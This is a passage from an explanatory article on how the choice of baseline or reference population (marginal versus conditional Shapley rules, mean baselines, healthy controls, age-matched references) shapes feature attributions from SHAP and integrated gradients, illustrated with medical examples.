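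The conditional rule is much harder to compute. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that if a patient's height is 5.879 feet, the dataset may contain nobody else of exactly that height, and the average then covers only the patient. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if all of a patient's values are unique, every feature gets the same attribution, whatever the model does with it. This is because the first feature to join narrows the matches to the patient alone, so v jumps to f(x) and later features add nothing, and each feature comes first equally often. In a dataset of 442 people with diabetes, adding a tiny amount of noise gave body mass index (BMI) and sex identical attributions.

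One remedy is to accept near matches, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of a tenth and a fifth of a standard deviation and got different attributions. Researchers can also assume that the features follow a bell-shaped joint distribution, or train a second model to estimate the prediction from incomplete records. Chen, Covert and colleagues warn that such estimates are difficult to check because the true conditional averages are unknown except in very simple cases.

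### A feature that copies another

The dispute over the two rules is clearest when one feature duplicates another, as when a record contains the same laboratory result twice. Let the model be f = x_1, and let x_2 be an exact copy of x_1 that the model does not use. Both features average 0 in the population, and both equal 1 for the patient.

Under either rule, v is 0 when neither feature is known and 1 whenever x_1 is known. When only x_2 is known, the marginal rule fills in x_1 from the whole population, so v({2}) is 0. The conditional rule fills it in from people whose x_2 is 1. Their x_1 is also 1, so v({2}) is 1. The two-player formula then gives x_1 and x_2 attributions of 1 and 0 under the marginal rule, and ½ each under the conditional rule.

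Janzing and colleagues introduced this example with yes-or-no features that average ½, where the attributions are ½ and 0 under the marginal rule and ¼ and ¼ under the conditional one. They regard the conditional result as plainly wrong because x_2 has no effect on the model's output. The result is still consistent with the Shapley axiom that a player who never changes the outcome gets nothing, because that axiom applies to v, and under the conditional rule v depends on x_2 even though f doesn't.

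The example also gives a reason to doubt the marginal rule. The models x_1, x_2 and 10x_1 − 9x_2 give the same prediction for every real patient, because the two features are always equal. The marginal rule gives attributions of 1 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 1 for the second, and 10 and −9 for the third, but the conditional rule gives ½ and ½ for all three. A clinician might reasonably be uneasy about an explanation that depends on how a model would treat patients who cannot exist.

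### Impossible patients

The marginal rule and baseline Shapley both run the model on records that combine a patient's values with background values, and these combinations can be impossible. Take a patient who is 1.80 m tall and weighs 120 kg, with a BMI of 37.0, and a background person with a BMI of 20.8. When height and weight are known but BMI is absent, the combined record has a height of 1.80 m, a weight of 120 kg and a BMI of 20.8. Nobody can have these three values, because BMI is weight divided by the square of height. Similarly, a patient with a blood pressure of 95/60 and a background person with 170/100 can produce a record of 95/100, in which the pressure between heartbeats is higher than the pressure during them.

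Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and every subset except the empty one and the full one produces a record that combines two people's values. If the software goes through every subset, a background dataset of 100 people therefore produces 102,200 mixed records for a single explanation. Many of them will be plausible, such as a record with one person's sex and another's age. But where features are closely related, as they often are in medicine, many will be implausible, even if the background dataset consists of real people.

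These records count towards the attributions, as do the unrealistic points on the path of integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected in 2017 that this could create artifacts when the Shapley value is applied to deep networks. The path of integrated gradients usually stays closer to the data when both endpoints are real people, because related features change together. The record halfway between the two people above has a height of 1.75 m, a weight of 90 kg and a BMI of 28.9, but the correct BMI for that height and weight is 29.4.

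The conditional rule avoids impossible patients in principle, because it fills in the absent features only with values that fit the known ones. How well it does this depends on how accurately the analyst can estimate which values fit.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal rule on causal grounds. They distinguish a property of the patient, such as weight, from the number in the model's weight field. Gaining weight also raises a patient's BMI, but changing the number in the weight field leaves the BMI field unchanged, and only the numbers in the fields cause the model's output. To find out what one field contributes, the analyst should therefore set it and let the other fields vary as they usually do, which is the marginal rule. The argument requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the computer.

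Lundberg and Lee defined the attributions in their widely used method with the conditional rule and used the marginal rule as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal rule is the correct one, and that attempts to approximate the conditional rule more closely therefore made the attributions worse.

Janzing and colleagues also report experiments on simulated data and measurements from smartphones in which marginal attributions for linear models had smaller errors than conditional ones. But they measured error against the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its mean. The marginal rule computes the same quantity for a linear model, so this result was almost guaranteed.

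The causal argument is convincing if the question is how the program turns numbers into a score. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that people sometimes have a different question, and that the right rule depends on the question. They give an example for each rule.

The case for the marginal rule comes from a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, Chen, Janizek and colleagues ranked the features by attribution and then set up to ten of them, in that order, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking, so an applicant who wants a better score from this model should prefer marginal attributions. However, the test favours the marginal rule because it changes one field at a time and leaves related fields alone, which a real applicant may not be able to do.

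The case for the conditional rule comes from leukaemia research, where researchers care more about the biology than the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a group of similar ones and drop the rest. The gene it keeps may not be one that affects the response, and the marginal rule gives the dropped genes no credit. The conditional rule shares credit across the group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal rule's did at every point in the list.

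However, this advantage did not require the conditional rule. When the researchers trained an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over similar genes, the marginal rule recovered about as many true genes. Tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

Another argument for the conditional rule is that it can help expose hidden discrimination. A lender may remove a protected characteristic from the model but still use other features that reveal it. The marginal attribution to the removed characteristic is then zero, which could wrongly reassure a regulator, while the conditional attribution can expose the connection. Chen, Janizek and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary analysis of correlations can also find these stand-in features. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that conditional attributions can also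 make a model appear to use a forbidden feature when it doesn't. They trained a model on only three of the ten features in the diabetes data, and the other seven still received conditional attributions. A nonzero conditional attribution shows that a feature is informative about the prediction, but not that the model uses it.

Under the conditional rule, attributions depend on which columns the analyst includes, which may be the rule's most awkward property for a clinician. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people in the United States to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added BMI to the explanation but not to the model, BMI received substantial credit and the attributions to the other features shrank, although the model's predictions had not changed.

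Chen, Janizek and colleagues conclude that the marginal rule is best for most uses, because most people want to explain the model itself. This reasoning applies to a clinician who asks why the software gave a patient a high score. But the conclusion is weakest where related features produce many impossible patients, and medical records contain many related features. If the features are independent, the two rules give the same attributions and no mixture of feature values is impossible. Chen, Janizek and colleagues therefore suggest research into rewriting a model's inputs as independent factors. A simpler partial measure is to leave out redundant columns before training, such as BMI when height and weight are present.

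### What the SHAP software does by default

Most analysts meet these rules through SHAP, the software package that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's paper. In its main interface, an analyst supplies a model and usually a table of background data. SHAP then replaces the absent features with values from the table and averages the model's outputs, which is the marginal rule. By default, SHAP uses at most 100 rows and samples from any larger table, according to the documentation of its masking function, so the attributions can depend on which rows it draws. Since version 0.52.0, which SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date to 28 May 2026, the software has logged a message when it samples the table.

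For linear models, SHAP uses Lundberg and Lee's formula, which multiplies each feature's weight by the feature's difference from its mean. The default comparison is therefore with the average patient in the table the analyst supplies. If that table is a single row of zeros, the baseline is zero. SHAP can also use correlations to estimate absent features from the known ones, much as the conditional rule does, but the analyst has to select this option.

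For models built from decision trees, the default depends on whether the analyst supplies background data. With background data, SHAP applies the marginal rule. Its documentation cites Janzing and colleagues and describes 100 to 1,000 random cases as a good size. Without background data, SHAP follows both sides of any branch that depends on an absent feature and weights them by how many training cases went each way, using counts stored in the model. Chen, Covert and colleagues class this as an approximation to the conditional rule. SHAP has made this choice automatically since version 0.47, released in March 2025, and the changes listed for the 0.53 release candidate do not alter it. Two hospitals could therefore run the same tree model on the same patient with default settings and get different attributions if only one supplied background data.

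## What happens when the baseline is an average

SHAP compares each patient with the average patient when the model is linear, and many analysts choose the same comparison with other methods and models. Sarpong and Commey list the population mean among the common reference points, along with zeros and samples from the training data.

### Why analysts choose the mean

A mean baseline requires little computation and few decisions. One pass through a table gives the mean of every column, and integrated gradients then needs only one path per patient, whereas expected gradients needs many. Analysts don't have to decide which potassium level is normal or which past patient could serve as a standard. They do have to choose which group to average, but they often use the training data because they already have it.

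Medical records also have no obvious alternative to an average baseline. In *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, Crabbé, Qian and colleagues (2021) apply a relative of integrated gradients to a prostate cancer model. They argue that a patient with no information makes little sense as a concept, so they use a patient with the average values of the training data as the baseline. Each attribution then describes a departure from the population average. Clinicians are already familiar with this kind of comparison. A bone density report, for example, shows how far a patient is from the average for people of the same age.

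The mean is also closer to the data than a baseline of zeros, because it is the point with the smallest average squared distance to the patients. However, it may still not resemble any actual patient.

### A mean that nobody chose

When an analyst standardises the data, a zero baseline becomes the average patient, often without the analyst noticing. Standardising subtracts the mean from each value and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of spread, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

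Suppose age in the invented risk score has a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 15, and systolic pressure has a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of 20. The standardized values for the patient aged 70 with a pressure of 150 are then (1, 1). The weights become 0.04 × 15 = 0.6 and 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, so weight times value gives 0.6 for age and 0.4 for pressure. These are the same attributions we got earlier by using the average patient as an explicit baseline.

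Standardising the data makes a zero baseline equal to the average, which can be an improvement even when it is unintended. The chaotic system that Higgs and colleagues studied never reaches the state where all raw coordinates are zero. With standardised data, a variable near its mean gets little attribution, which they consider appropriate.

The patient that a baseline of zero represents depends on how the data were prepared, which few readers of an attribution will ever see. If the analyst rescales each feature to run from 0 to 1, zero is the lowest value in the data. If the analyst standardises the measurements but leaves yes-or-no fields as 0 and 1, as many do, the baseline is a person of average age and blood pressure who has no diagnoses and is of whichever sex the hospital codes as 0. These averages come from the training data and stay with the model, so a hospital that buys a model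 compares its own patients with averages from a different group of patients.

The mean is also easier to justify as a baseline when analysts have used it to fill gaps in the records before training, as they often do. The model is then trained on many examples in which the mean replaces an unknown value, so there is some reason to treat the mean as representing missing information.

### Two things called "the population average"

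A clinician might read in a note beside the attributions that they compare the patient with the population average, which could refer to either of two calculations. The analyst may have averaged everyone's features into one artificial record and run the model on that, in which case the attributions add up to f(x) − f(E[x]), where E is the average over the population. Or the analyst may have compared the patient with many real people and averaged the results, as expected gradients and the marginal rule do, in which case the attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(x)].

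A model's prediction for the average patient can be far from its average prediction. In an invented model with one feature, the predicted risk is (BMI − 25)²/100, so it is higher for both thin and heavy people. If half the population has a BMI of 20 and half has a BMI of 30, everyone has a predicted risk of 0.25. The average BMI is 25, which nobody has, and the predicted risk at that BMI is 0.

| Patient's BMI | Predicted risk | Attribution with the mean baseline | Attribution with real people as baselines |
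|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 27 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

For the patient with a BMI of 30, the mean baseline attributes 0.25 to BMI, while the comparison with real people attributes 0. Both values are correct, because the patient's risk is 0.25 higher than it would be at a BMI of 25 and the same as everyone else's. For a new patient with a BMI of 27, the two attributions differ even in sign.

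The mean baseline gives the more useful answer here, since a clinician would want to know that this patient's weight is a problem, however common the problem is. But it does so only because the average BMI happens to be the healthiest one. If half the population had a BMI of 25 and half had a BMI of 35, the average BMI would be 30, with a risk of 0.25, and the mean baseline would attribute −0.25 to a healthy BMI of 25.

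When patients are compared with real people, their totals average to zero over the whole population, a property readers may take for granted. It may not hold with the mean baseline. In the table's population, for example, everyone has a higher risk than the average patient, so every total is positive.

A formula shows where the gap comes from. For any model made up of squares, products and weighted sums of features,

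E[f(x)] − f(E[x]) = ½ × sum over i and j of c_ij × Cov(x_i, x_j)

Here c_ij is the rate at which the slope for feature i changes as feature j changes, and Cov(x_i, x_j) is the covariance of the two features, which measures how much they vary together. The covariance of a feature with itself is its variance. In the BMI example, c is 0.02 and the variance is 25, so the gap is ½ × 0.02 × 25 = 0.25. For other smooth models the formula is an approximation. The gap is large when the model bends, or combines features, in directions where the patients differ a lot.

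In SHAP, the choice can depend on a single line of code. If the analyst supplies a table of past patients, SHAP compares against real people. Averaging the table into a single row first produces the artificial patient instead. Intermediate options are possible with k-means clustering, which groups similar cases. Chen, Covert and colleagues mention it as a way to cover the data with only a few baselines. The centre of each group is itself an average patient, so using one group gives the mean baseline. With two groups in the BMI example, the centres are 20 and 30, and the attributions exactly match those from the comparison with real people.

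### Where the mean does no harm

In a weighted sum, the slopes are constant, so every c_ij is zero and f(E[x]) equals E[f(x)]. The individual attributions also agree, as they did for the invented risk score. Chen, Covert and colleagues give this as the reason the mean may be a good baseline for linear models.

Using the mean as the baseline also removes a problem that a zero baseline has with coded categories. In one example, a linear model takes height, weight and sex as inputs. With a zero baseline, a man's sex gets an attribution of 0 under one coding and −10 under the opposite coding, although the model's predictions are identical. With the mean baseline, the attribution is the same under both codings. Swapping the codes reverses the sign of both the coefficient for sex and the man's distance from the mean, so their product, which is the attribution, stays the same. Changing an input's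 unit or shifting its zero point leaves the attribution unchanged for a similar reason.

Analysts often take logarithms of laboratory values that span a wide range, and this can change the average patient. If three patients have values of 1, 10 and 100, their mean is 37, but the mean of their logarithms corresponds to 10. Two analysts with the same model and patients can therefore get different average patients, depending on whether they average before or after taking logarithms.

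Many clinical risk scores are almost linear. Logistic regression, for example, computes a weighted sum called the log-odds and converts it to a probability using an S-shaped curve. Suppose half the patients have log-odds of −4, a risk of 2 per cent, and half have log-odds of 0, a risk of 50 per cent. The average predicted risk is 26 per cent, but the average patient, with log-odds of −2, has a predicted risk of 12 per cent.

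A patient with log-odds of −1 has a risk of 27 per cent, which is 15 percentage points above the average patient's risk but only 1 point above the average risk. A clinician might call the patient high-risk based on the first comparison and ordinary based on the second. In log-odds, the attributions total 1 with either baseline. The mean baseline is therefore harmless for logistic regression as long as the attributions explain the log-odds, which are harder to interpret than probabilities.

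### A patient who cannot exist

The average of a yes-or-no field is a fraction. If half the patients are women, the average patient is half female and half male. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that this value never occurs in the data. The problem gets worse with fields that have more than two unordered categories. If a hospital codes the blood groups O, A, B and AB as 1 to 4, an average of 1.7 falls between O and A and doesn't correspond to any blood group.

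If sex is coded as 0 for male and 1 for female, a linear model's output at 0.5 is halfway between its outputs for a man and a woman, so an average value causes no problem. A neural network was never trained on that value, so its output there may not be sensible. A decision tree will typically split the field at 0.5, so it treats an average patient with a sex of 0.51 as female and one with 0.49 as male, and a few extra admissions could switch the baseline from one sex to the other.

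Combinations of features can be impossible too. Consider a diabetes clinic where half the patients have type 1, half have type 2, and nobody has both. Let x_1 and x_2 be 0/1 indicators for type 1 and type 2, and suppose a model has learned f = x_1 · x_2. This is harmless for real patients, who all score 0. But the average patient is (0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.25, higher than anyone in the clinic.

A patient with type 1 is (1, 0) and scores 0, so the attributions must sum to −0.25. Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley both assign 0.125 to x_1 and −0.375 to x_2. A clinician would conclude that having type 1 raises this patient's score a little and not having type 2 lowers it a lot, even though every patient in the clinic has the same score.

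Using real people as baselines corrects the total, which becomes 0, but not the individual attributions, which are 0.25 and −0.25. The Shapley calculation still combines the patient's type 1 with another person's type 2, and the straight path from (0, 1) to (1, 0) still runs through (0.5, 0.5).

If the two conditions occurred independently, each in half the patients, their covariance would be zero. A quarter of the patients would then score 1, the average score would be 0.25, and the mean baseline would give the same attributions as using real people as baselines. The problem arises when the model multiplies features that are correlated in the data.

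The average patient can be rare even when nothing in their record is impossible. Suppose "near average" means being in the middle third of patients on a feature. With ten unrelated features, only one patient in 59,049 is near average on all of them. Related features make such patients more common, but medical records often have hundreds of features. Sarpong and Commey likewise note that the population mean may lie on or near the region that the data occupy and still be highly atypical.

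### Average images and average states

Averaging photographs removes most of their structure. According to Sarpong and Commey, the mean of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to train image classifiers, is a uniform grey image. Chen, Covert and colleagues warn that this baseline, like a black one, understates the importance of regions that resemble it.

Medical scans suit averaging better, because software can align them so that the same part of the body appears in the same place. *Contrastive self-supervised learning for neurodegenerative disorder classification* explains classifications of brain scans using integrated gradients with 50 steps and the mean scan of cognitively normal people as the baseline. An average of many brain scans still looks like a brain, but it is blurred because the folds differ from person to person. Some of the attribution may therefore reflect the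 difference in sharpness between the baseline and the scan being explained.

*Elucidating salient site-specific functional connectivity features and site-invariant biomarkers in schizophrenia* treats the average of the healthy controls in the training data as the clear choice of baseline. The printed formula has a minus sign where a plus belongs; taken literally, its path would lead away from the patient. The study's features measure how closely activity in pairs of brain regions rises and falls together. Averages of such features can mislead as well. If two regions are correlated at 0.6 in one person and −0.6 in another, the average is 0, which suggests the regions are unrelated even though they are strongly related in both people. Both studies average healthy people rather than everyone, which changes what the attributions measure.

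For brain activity, *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) averages comparisons, as expected gradients does, instead of averaging inputs. It argues that a zero baseline is hard to justify because activity in the resting brain is rarely flat at zero.

The average state of a changing system can be impossible in a stricter sense, in that the system can never reach it. Higgs and colleagues used the mean state as the baseline for the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that began as a simplified model of fluid convection. The system's state (x, y, z) moves around two mirror-image lobes, so x and y both average zero over a long run. But once x and y are both exactly zero, the equations keep them there while z shrinks towards zero, so the chaotic path can never pass through its average.

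This also makes f(E[x]) differ from E[f(x)]. The network forecasts the state 0.25 time units ahead. The equations reduce z to about half its value in that time if the system starts from the mean state. But across the states the system visits, the average forecast of z stays at the long-run mean. The training data don't particularly constrain the network to follow the equations at the mean state, but if it does, the baseline forecast of z is about half the average forecast.

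Integrated gradients and SHAP nevertheless gave similar results with this baseline, and both ranked y as the most important input. Because both methods used the same baseline, their agreement is weak evidence that it was sound. For real weather, Higgs and colleagues suggest that a suitable baseline might be the average for that day of the year, another forecast from the same set, or a reference forecast.

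### Mixing a zero map with a mean map

Some researchers use both zero and the mean as baselines. In *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) trained networks to recognise from a brain scan what a person was doing, such as looking at faces or moving a hand. They ran integrated gradients once from an all-zero scan and once from the average of all scans in the dataset, then averaged the two results.

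The mixture is the same as expected gradients with two baselines, and its attributions add up to f(x) minus the average of f(0) and f(E[x]). In a linear model, it is also the same as using one baseline halfway between zero and the mean. For the invented risk score, that baseline is a person aged 27.5 with a systolic pressure of 65. Age and pressure then each get an attribution of 1.7, although pressure ranked first with the zero baseline and age ranked first with the average patient.

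The mixture is easier to defend for brain scans, where zero has a meaning. In two of the three datasets, the scan values estimate how strongly each spot responded relative to periods when people only looked at a cross, so zero means no extra response. The zero map shows what distinguishes looking at faces from looking at a cross, and the mean map shows what distinguishes it from the average task. Thomas and colleagues found that integrated gradients was among the methods that best identified the activity their networks relied on. But they evaluated the mixture as a whole, so the result doesn't favour either baseline. Their test also removed activity by setting it to zero, which is also the value of the zero baseline.

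### Averages of diagnosis codes

Many newer clinical models are transformers, a kind of neural network first developed for text. They process a patient's record as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests. Code numbers are only labels, so an analyst cannot interpolate between them. An index of 61.25, an example from the documentation of PyHealth, a software library for such models, corresponds to no code. Analysts therefore apply integrated gradients to the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model turns each code, and add up the attributions within each list to get one number per code.

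This moves the baseline into a space where no clinician can judge it, and papers choose different baselines. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) uses a list of zeros for every code. For laboratory tests, it starts from the sum of one embedding for the test and another for the result's percentile, so the attribution covers both the ordering of the test and its result. *BiPETE* (2025), a model that predicts alcohol and substance use disorders, uses a sequence of padding tokens, which normally fill short records up to a standard length.

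*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that most language models never learn to interpret zeros or padding as missing information. The paper's model is trained to fill in words hidden by a special mask token at any position in the text, so it learns to treat the mask as "unknown", and the mask can serve as a baseline. The same objection applies to a mean embedding, which no model has seen in training either.

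The argument for the mean is that it stays close to the data. *Group-Sparse Manifold-Aware Integrated Gradients for Multimodal Transformers on EHR Trajectories* (Amirahmadi, Etminani and Ohlsson, 2026) averages the input embeddings over a validation set, data held out of training, aiming to keep the points along the path near typical sequences in embedding space. The paper tests this baseline on predicting new heart failure in MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital, and early death in MDC, a Swedish population study.

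Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are two common measures of how well attributions reflect the model. Comprehensiveness is the change in the prediction after the analyst removes the codes with the highest attributions, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the change when only those codes remain, and it should be small. The mean baseline improved both.

Amirahmadi and colleagues also report a reduction of 9 to 18 per cent in a measure that is low when a few codes carry most of the attribution. This gain comes from a separate technique, so it isn't evidence for the mean baseline. The technique hardly changed comprehensiveness or sufficiency. It keeps the straight path but replaces α with t^θ, choosing θ for each patient so that the calculation moves faster along some stretches than others. An exact integral doesn't depend on speed, so any change in the attributions must come from which points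 the calculation samples or how it weights them.

A comparison on ordinary text gives less reason to prefer the mean. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) tested four baselines on a transformer that rates how goal-directed a text is, using more than 4,700 tweets and sentences and 300 steps per path. Zeros, padding and the mean embedding did about equally well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The mask token did worse by a statistically significant margin.

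The models differ, which may explain why the mask did poorly here despite the argument for it. This model is built on RoBERTa, whose original training masked only a minority of the words in a text, so a text made up entirely of masks was unlike its training data. A mask is probably a good baseline only for a model that has learned to handle such texts.

Aghababaei and colleagues chose a baseline of zeros, mainly because the model's output for it was usually closest to zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. In longer texts, the mean embedding had the highest output of the baselines. With the same number of steps, its attributions were also among the worst at adding up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the model's outputs for the text and the baseline. Part of that may be arithmetic, since they divide the error by this difference, which is small when the two outputs are close.

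The two results are compatible because they come from different averages. Aghababaei and colleagues averaged over all of RoBERTa's input embeddings, so a rare word presumably counts as much as a common one. An average over patients' records gives more weight to common codes, so it should be closer to the model's usual inputs. If embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, their average would be close to zero, and the average and zero baselines would be nearly the same. In RoBERTa the two baselines produced different outputs, so they weren't quite the same.

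A mean embedding represents an average code, not an average patient. A baseline sequence filled with it describes someone who receives the same nonexistent diagnosis at every entry in the record. The improvement that Amirahmadi and colleagues measured is a reason to use this baseline to find the codes that drive a prediction, but the baseline doesn't give clinicians a realistic patient to compare theirs with.

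## Which patients form the reference, and how a clinician should read the result

Even when the average patient is realistic enough for the model to handle, the analyst still has to decide whom to average. A hospital could compare a patient with everyone in its records, healthy volunteers, people of the same age, or the other patients on the ward. The attributions mean something different for each group, so a clinician needs to know which one was used.

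Lactate can build up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Healthy people at rest have about 1 mmol/L, and very ill people often have much more. Suppose a risk score adds 0.3 points for each mmol/L of lactate and 0.01 points for each beat per minute of heart rate. A patient in intensive care has a lactate of 3.2 mmol/L and a heart rate of 110 beats per minute. The table gives the attributions for four invented references.

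| Reference (lactate, heart rate) | Attribution to lactate | Attribution to heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average intensive-care patient (3.0, 90) | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Average healthy person (1.0, 70) | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Average patient in septic shock (4.5, 115) | −0.39 | −0.05 |
| The same patient six hours earlier (4.2, 120) | −0.30 | −0.10 |

Lactate receives eleven times as much attribution against the healthy average as against the intensive-care average, although the patient's lactate is 3.2 in both cases. It ranks first in one explanation and second in the other. A raised lactate receives very little attribution when most of the reference population also has one.

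Both rows are correct. The intensive-care average shows how this patient differs from the others on the ward, which might help a doctor decide whom to see first. The healthy average shows what is wrong with the patient by ordinary standards. A doctor who reads the first row as if it were the second could mistakenly conclude that the lactate is fine.

### What a positive attribution means

A positive attribution means that the patient's value raises the model's output relative to its output for the reference. If the model is a weighted sum, replacing the patient's lactate with the reference's would lower the score by exactly the attribution for lactate. In other models, the same replacement may change the output by a different amount.

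A positive attribution does not mean that the value is abnormal. A healthy person with a lactate of 1.2 gets 0.06 against the healthy average of 1.0, the same attribution that the intensive-care patient gets for a lactate of 3.2 against the ward's average. A negative attribution is not reassuring either. Lactate gets −0.39 in the third row only because patients in septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, tend to have even more of it.

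A positive attribution does not show that the value causes the outcome. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* describes BERT-LER, a model used to predict which patients with controlled asthma will lose control of it within a year. Prescriptions for albuterol, a quick-relief inhaler, were among the strongest predictors. People with unstable asthma use these inhalers more often, so the prescriptions are a sign of existing trouble. A clinician who mistook the attribution for a causal effect might stop prescribing albuterol to the patients who need it most.

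Laboratory tests raise a similar problem, because doctors order some of them mainly for people already in hospital. The paper warns that an attribution to a test may partly reflect where and why a doctor ordered it.

Changing the value also might not help the patient. A treatment that cleared lactate from the blood without restoring the oxygen supply would lower the invented score by up to 0.66 points but might leave the patient just as ill.

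### Random samples or normal tissue

In an early comparison of two references, Withnell, Zhang and colleagues (*XOmiVAE*, 2021) trained a network to recognise 33 types of cancer from the activity of 58,043 genes. They explained its breast cancer predictions twice with a version of SHAP for neural networks, first using a random selection of training samples as the reference and then using normal breast tissue. The two lists of the 50 most important genes shared 25 genes.

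Two lists of 50 picked at random from so many genes would usually share none, so both references picked up some of the same signal. Much of the disagreement probably comes from asking different questions. Only 407 of the 9,081 samples were normal tissue, so a random selection consists mostly of other cancers. Against that reference, a gene can stand out merely because breast tissue expresses it, cancerous or not. The top gene in the first list encodes mammaglobin A, a protein highly specific to breast tissue.

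When normal breast tissue was the reference, genes involved in the material between cells became more prominent. Other research links these genes to the growth of breast cancer. Withnell and colleagues suggest that this reference brings out the genes that lead to cancer because both sides of the comparison are breast tissue. Some of the difference between the gene lists could also be noise, since two random selections wouldn't produce identical lists either.

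A pathologist who doesn't know where a tumour started would want the first list, and a researcher who studies how breast cancer develops would want the second. When Withnell and colleagues looked for the genes the network used to distinguish women from men, they again chose the reference to fit the question, using samples from the opposite sex.

### Healthy controls

Studies of a disease usually include healthy people for comparison, called controls, and their average is a convenient baseline. *Elucidating salient site-specific functional connectivity features and site-invariant biomarkers in schizophrenia* uses this baseline for a network that recognises schizophrenia from brain connections. The attributions therefore show which departures from the average healthy brain led the network to its diagnosis. The paper interprets them this way, concluding that for the strongest features, a shift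 away from the healthy average makes the network more likely to predict schizophrenia.

This reading is fair for the group but may not hold for every patient. The paper averages the sizes of the attributions and ignores their signs, so a connection could rank highly even if it pushed the model's prediction towards the diagnosis for some patients and away from it for others.

For dementia diagnoses, *Contrastive self-supervised learning for neurodegenerative disorder classification* uses the mean healthy scan as its baseline without giving a reason. The results look plausible because the attributions highlight regions where each disease is known to destroy tissue: the hippocampus in Alzheimer's disease, and the insula and frontal lobe in the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, a disease that changes personality and conduct.

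Patients and controls can differ in more than the disease. If the mean scan combines the controls from all three training groups, their average age is about 73, and 57 per cent of the scans come from women. The patients with the behavioural variant have an average age of 62, and two-thirds of their scans come from men. Brains shrink with age, so a reference eleven years older already includes some shrinkage from ageing, and the attributions may understate how much tissue these patients have lost. The patients with Alzheimer's disease are about three years older than the reference, so some of their ordinary ageing may count as evidence of disease. Controls from the same research programme as the frontotemporal patients have an average age of 64 and would match those patients more closely.

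### Healthy people of the same age

*A sex-adjusted 7-biomarker clinical aging clock for translational preventative medicine* (Meyer, Mejia and colleagues, 2025) matches the reference to each person's age. Its ageing clock is a neural network that estimates a person's age from six blood measurements and sex. A person whose estimated age is higher than their true age counts as biologically older.

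Meyer and colleagues give SHAP a separate background dataset for each person, consisting of healthy people within about two years of that person's age. "Healthy" means having no recorded diagnosis and taking no long-term medication. The attributions then explain why the person's blood looks older or younger than that of healthy people the same age. With one reference for everybody, they would explain why a 75-year-old's blood looks older than the average person's, and much of the explanation would be the person's age.

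They also adjust the starting point, because the network's raw estimates are too high for young people and too low for old people. Suppose healthy 75-year-olds typically get a raw estimate of 62, and a 75-year-old with kidney disease gets 70, so the attributions add up to 8 years. Adding 13 to both estimates moves the starting point to 75 and the patient's corrected age to 83, without changing any attribution. A clinician can then read the total as years above the patient's real age.

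In people with chronic kidney disease, creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, received the largest attributions. This is encouraging, since the network was trained only on healthy people. The choice of reference also influenced the clock itself, because Meyer and colleagues used these attributions to discard the least useful blood tests until six remained.

Matching the reference to the patient's age removes part of the effect of blood pressure from the explanation, along with the effect of age. In the invented score for age and blood pressure, pressure rises with age, so the average 70-year-old has a pressure of 137.5, compared with 130 for the whole population. A 70-year-old with a pressure of 150 gets 0.25 for pressure when compared with other 70-year-olds, and 0.40 when compared with the population. The difference of 0.15 comes from the rise in pressure that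 is usual by that age. That rise isn't harmless just because it is common, and doctors treat high blood pressure in 70-year-olds.

Restricting the reference to healthy people has the opposite effect. Meyer and colleagues point out that people who age quickly are more likely to have died by an advanced age, so the survivors in a dataset are biologically young for their age. People who reach 80 with no diagnosis and no long-term medication are an even more select group, whereas many 30-year-olds meet those criteria. An 80-year-old with ordinary results for that age may therefore get positive attributions. The attributions alone don't show whether this effect or the first one is larger.

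### Averages within a subgroup

In *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) predicted falls and related injuries among 245,614 people over 50 in south-east Scotland. Their model was a random survival forest, which combines many decision trees to predict how soon an event will happen. They applied SHAP separately to a low-risk group, whose predicted risks were close to the average for patients who did not fall, and a high-risk group, whose predicted risks were close to the average for patients who did. These groups contain the patients whose predictions SHAP explains, although they are easy to mistake for references.

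The supplement describes the reference as an "average healthy patient", because a measurement indicates risk only when it departs from its typical value. According to the figure captions, when Yan and colleagues divide patients by age or another feature, they use a narrower reference for each subgroup, the average of every feature within it. In one comparison, the reference is an average low-risk patient under 65, calculated from people of that age with no record of a fall.

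People who haven't fallen are not necessarily healthy. In this cohort, 77 per cent of them had a prescription for opioid painkillers, 21 per cent had high blood pressure and 3 per cent had osteoporosis. If their average were the reference for a weighted sum, a patient's opioid prescription would receive an attribution of only 0.23 times its weight, while osteoporosis would receive 0.97 times its weight. Osteoporosis would then look about four times as important as the prescription even if the two weights were equal.

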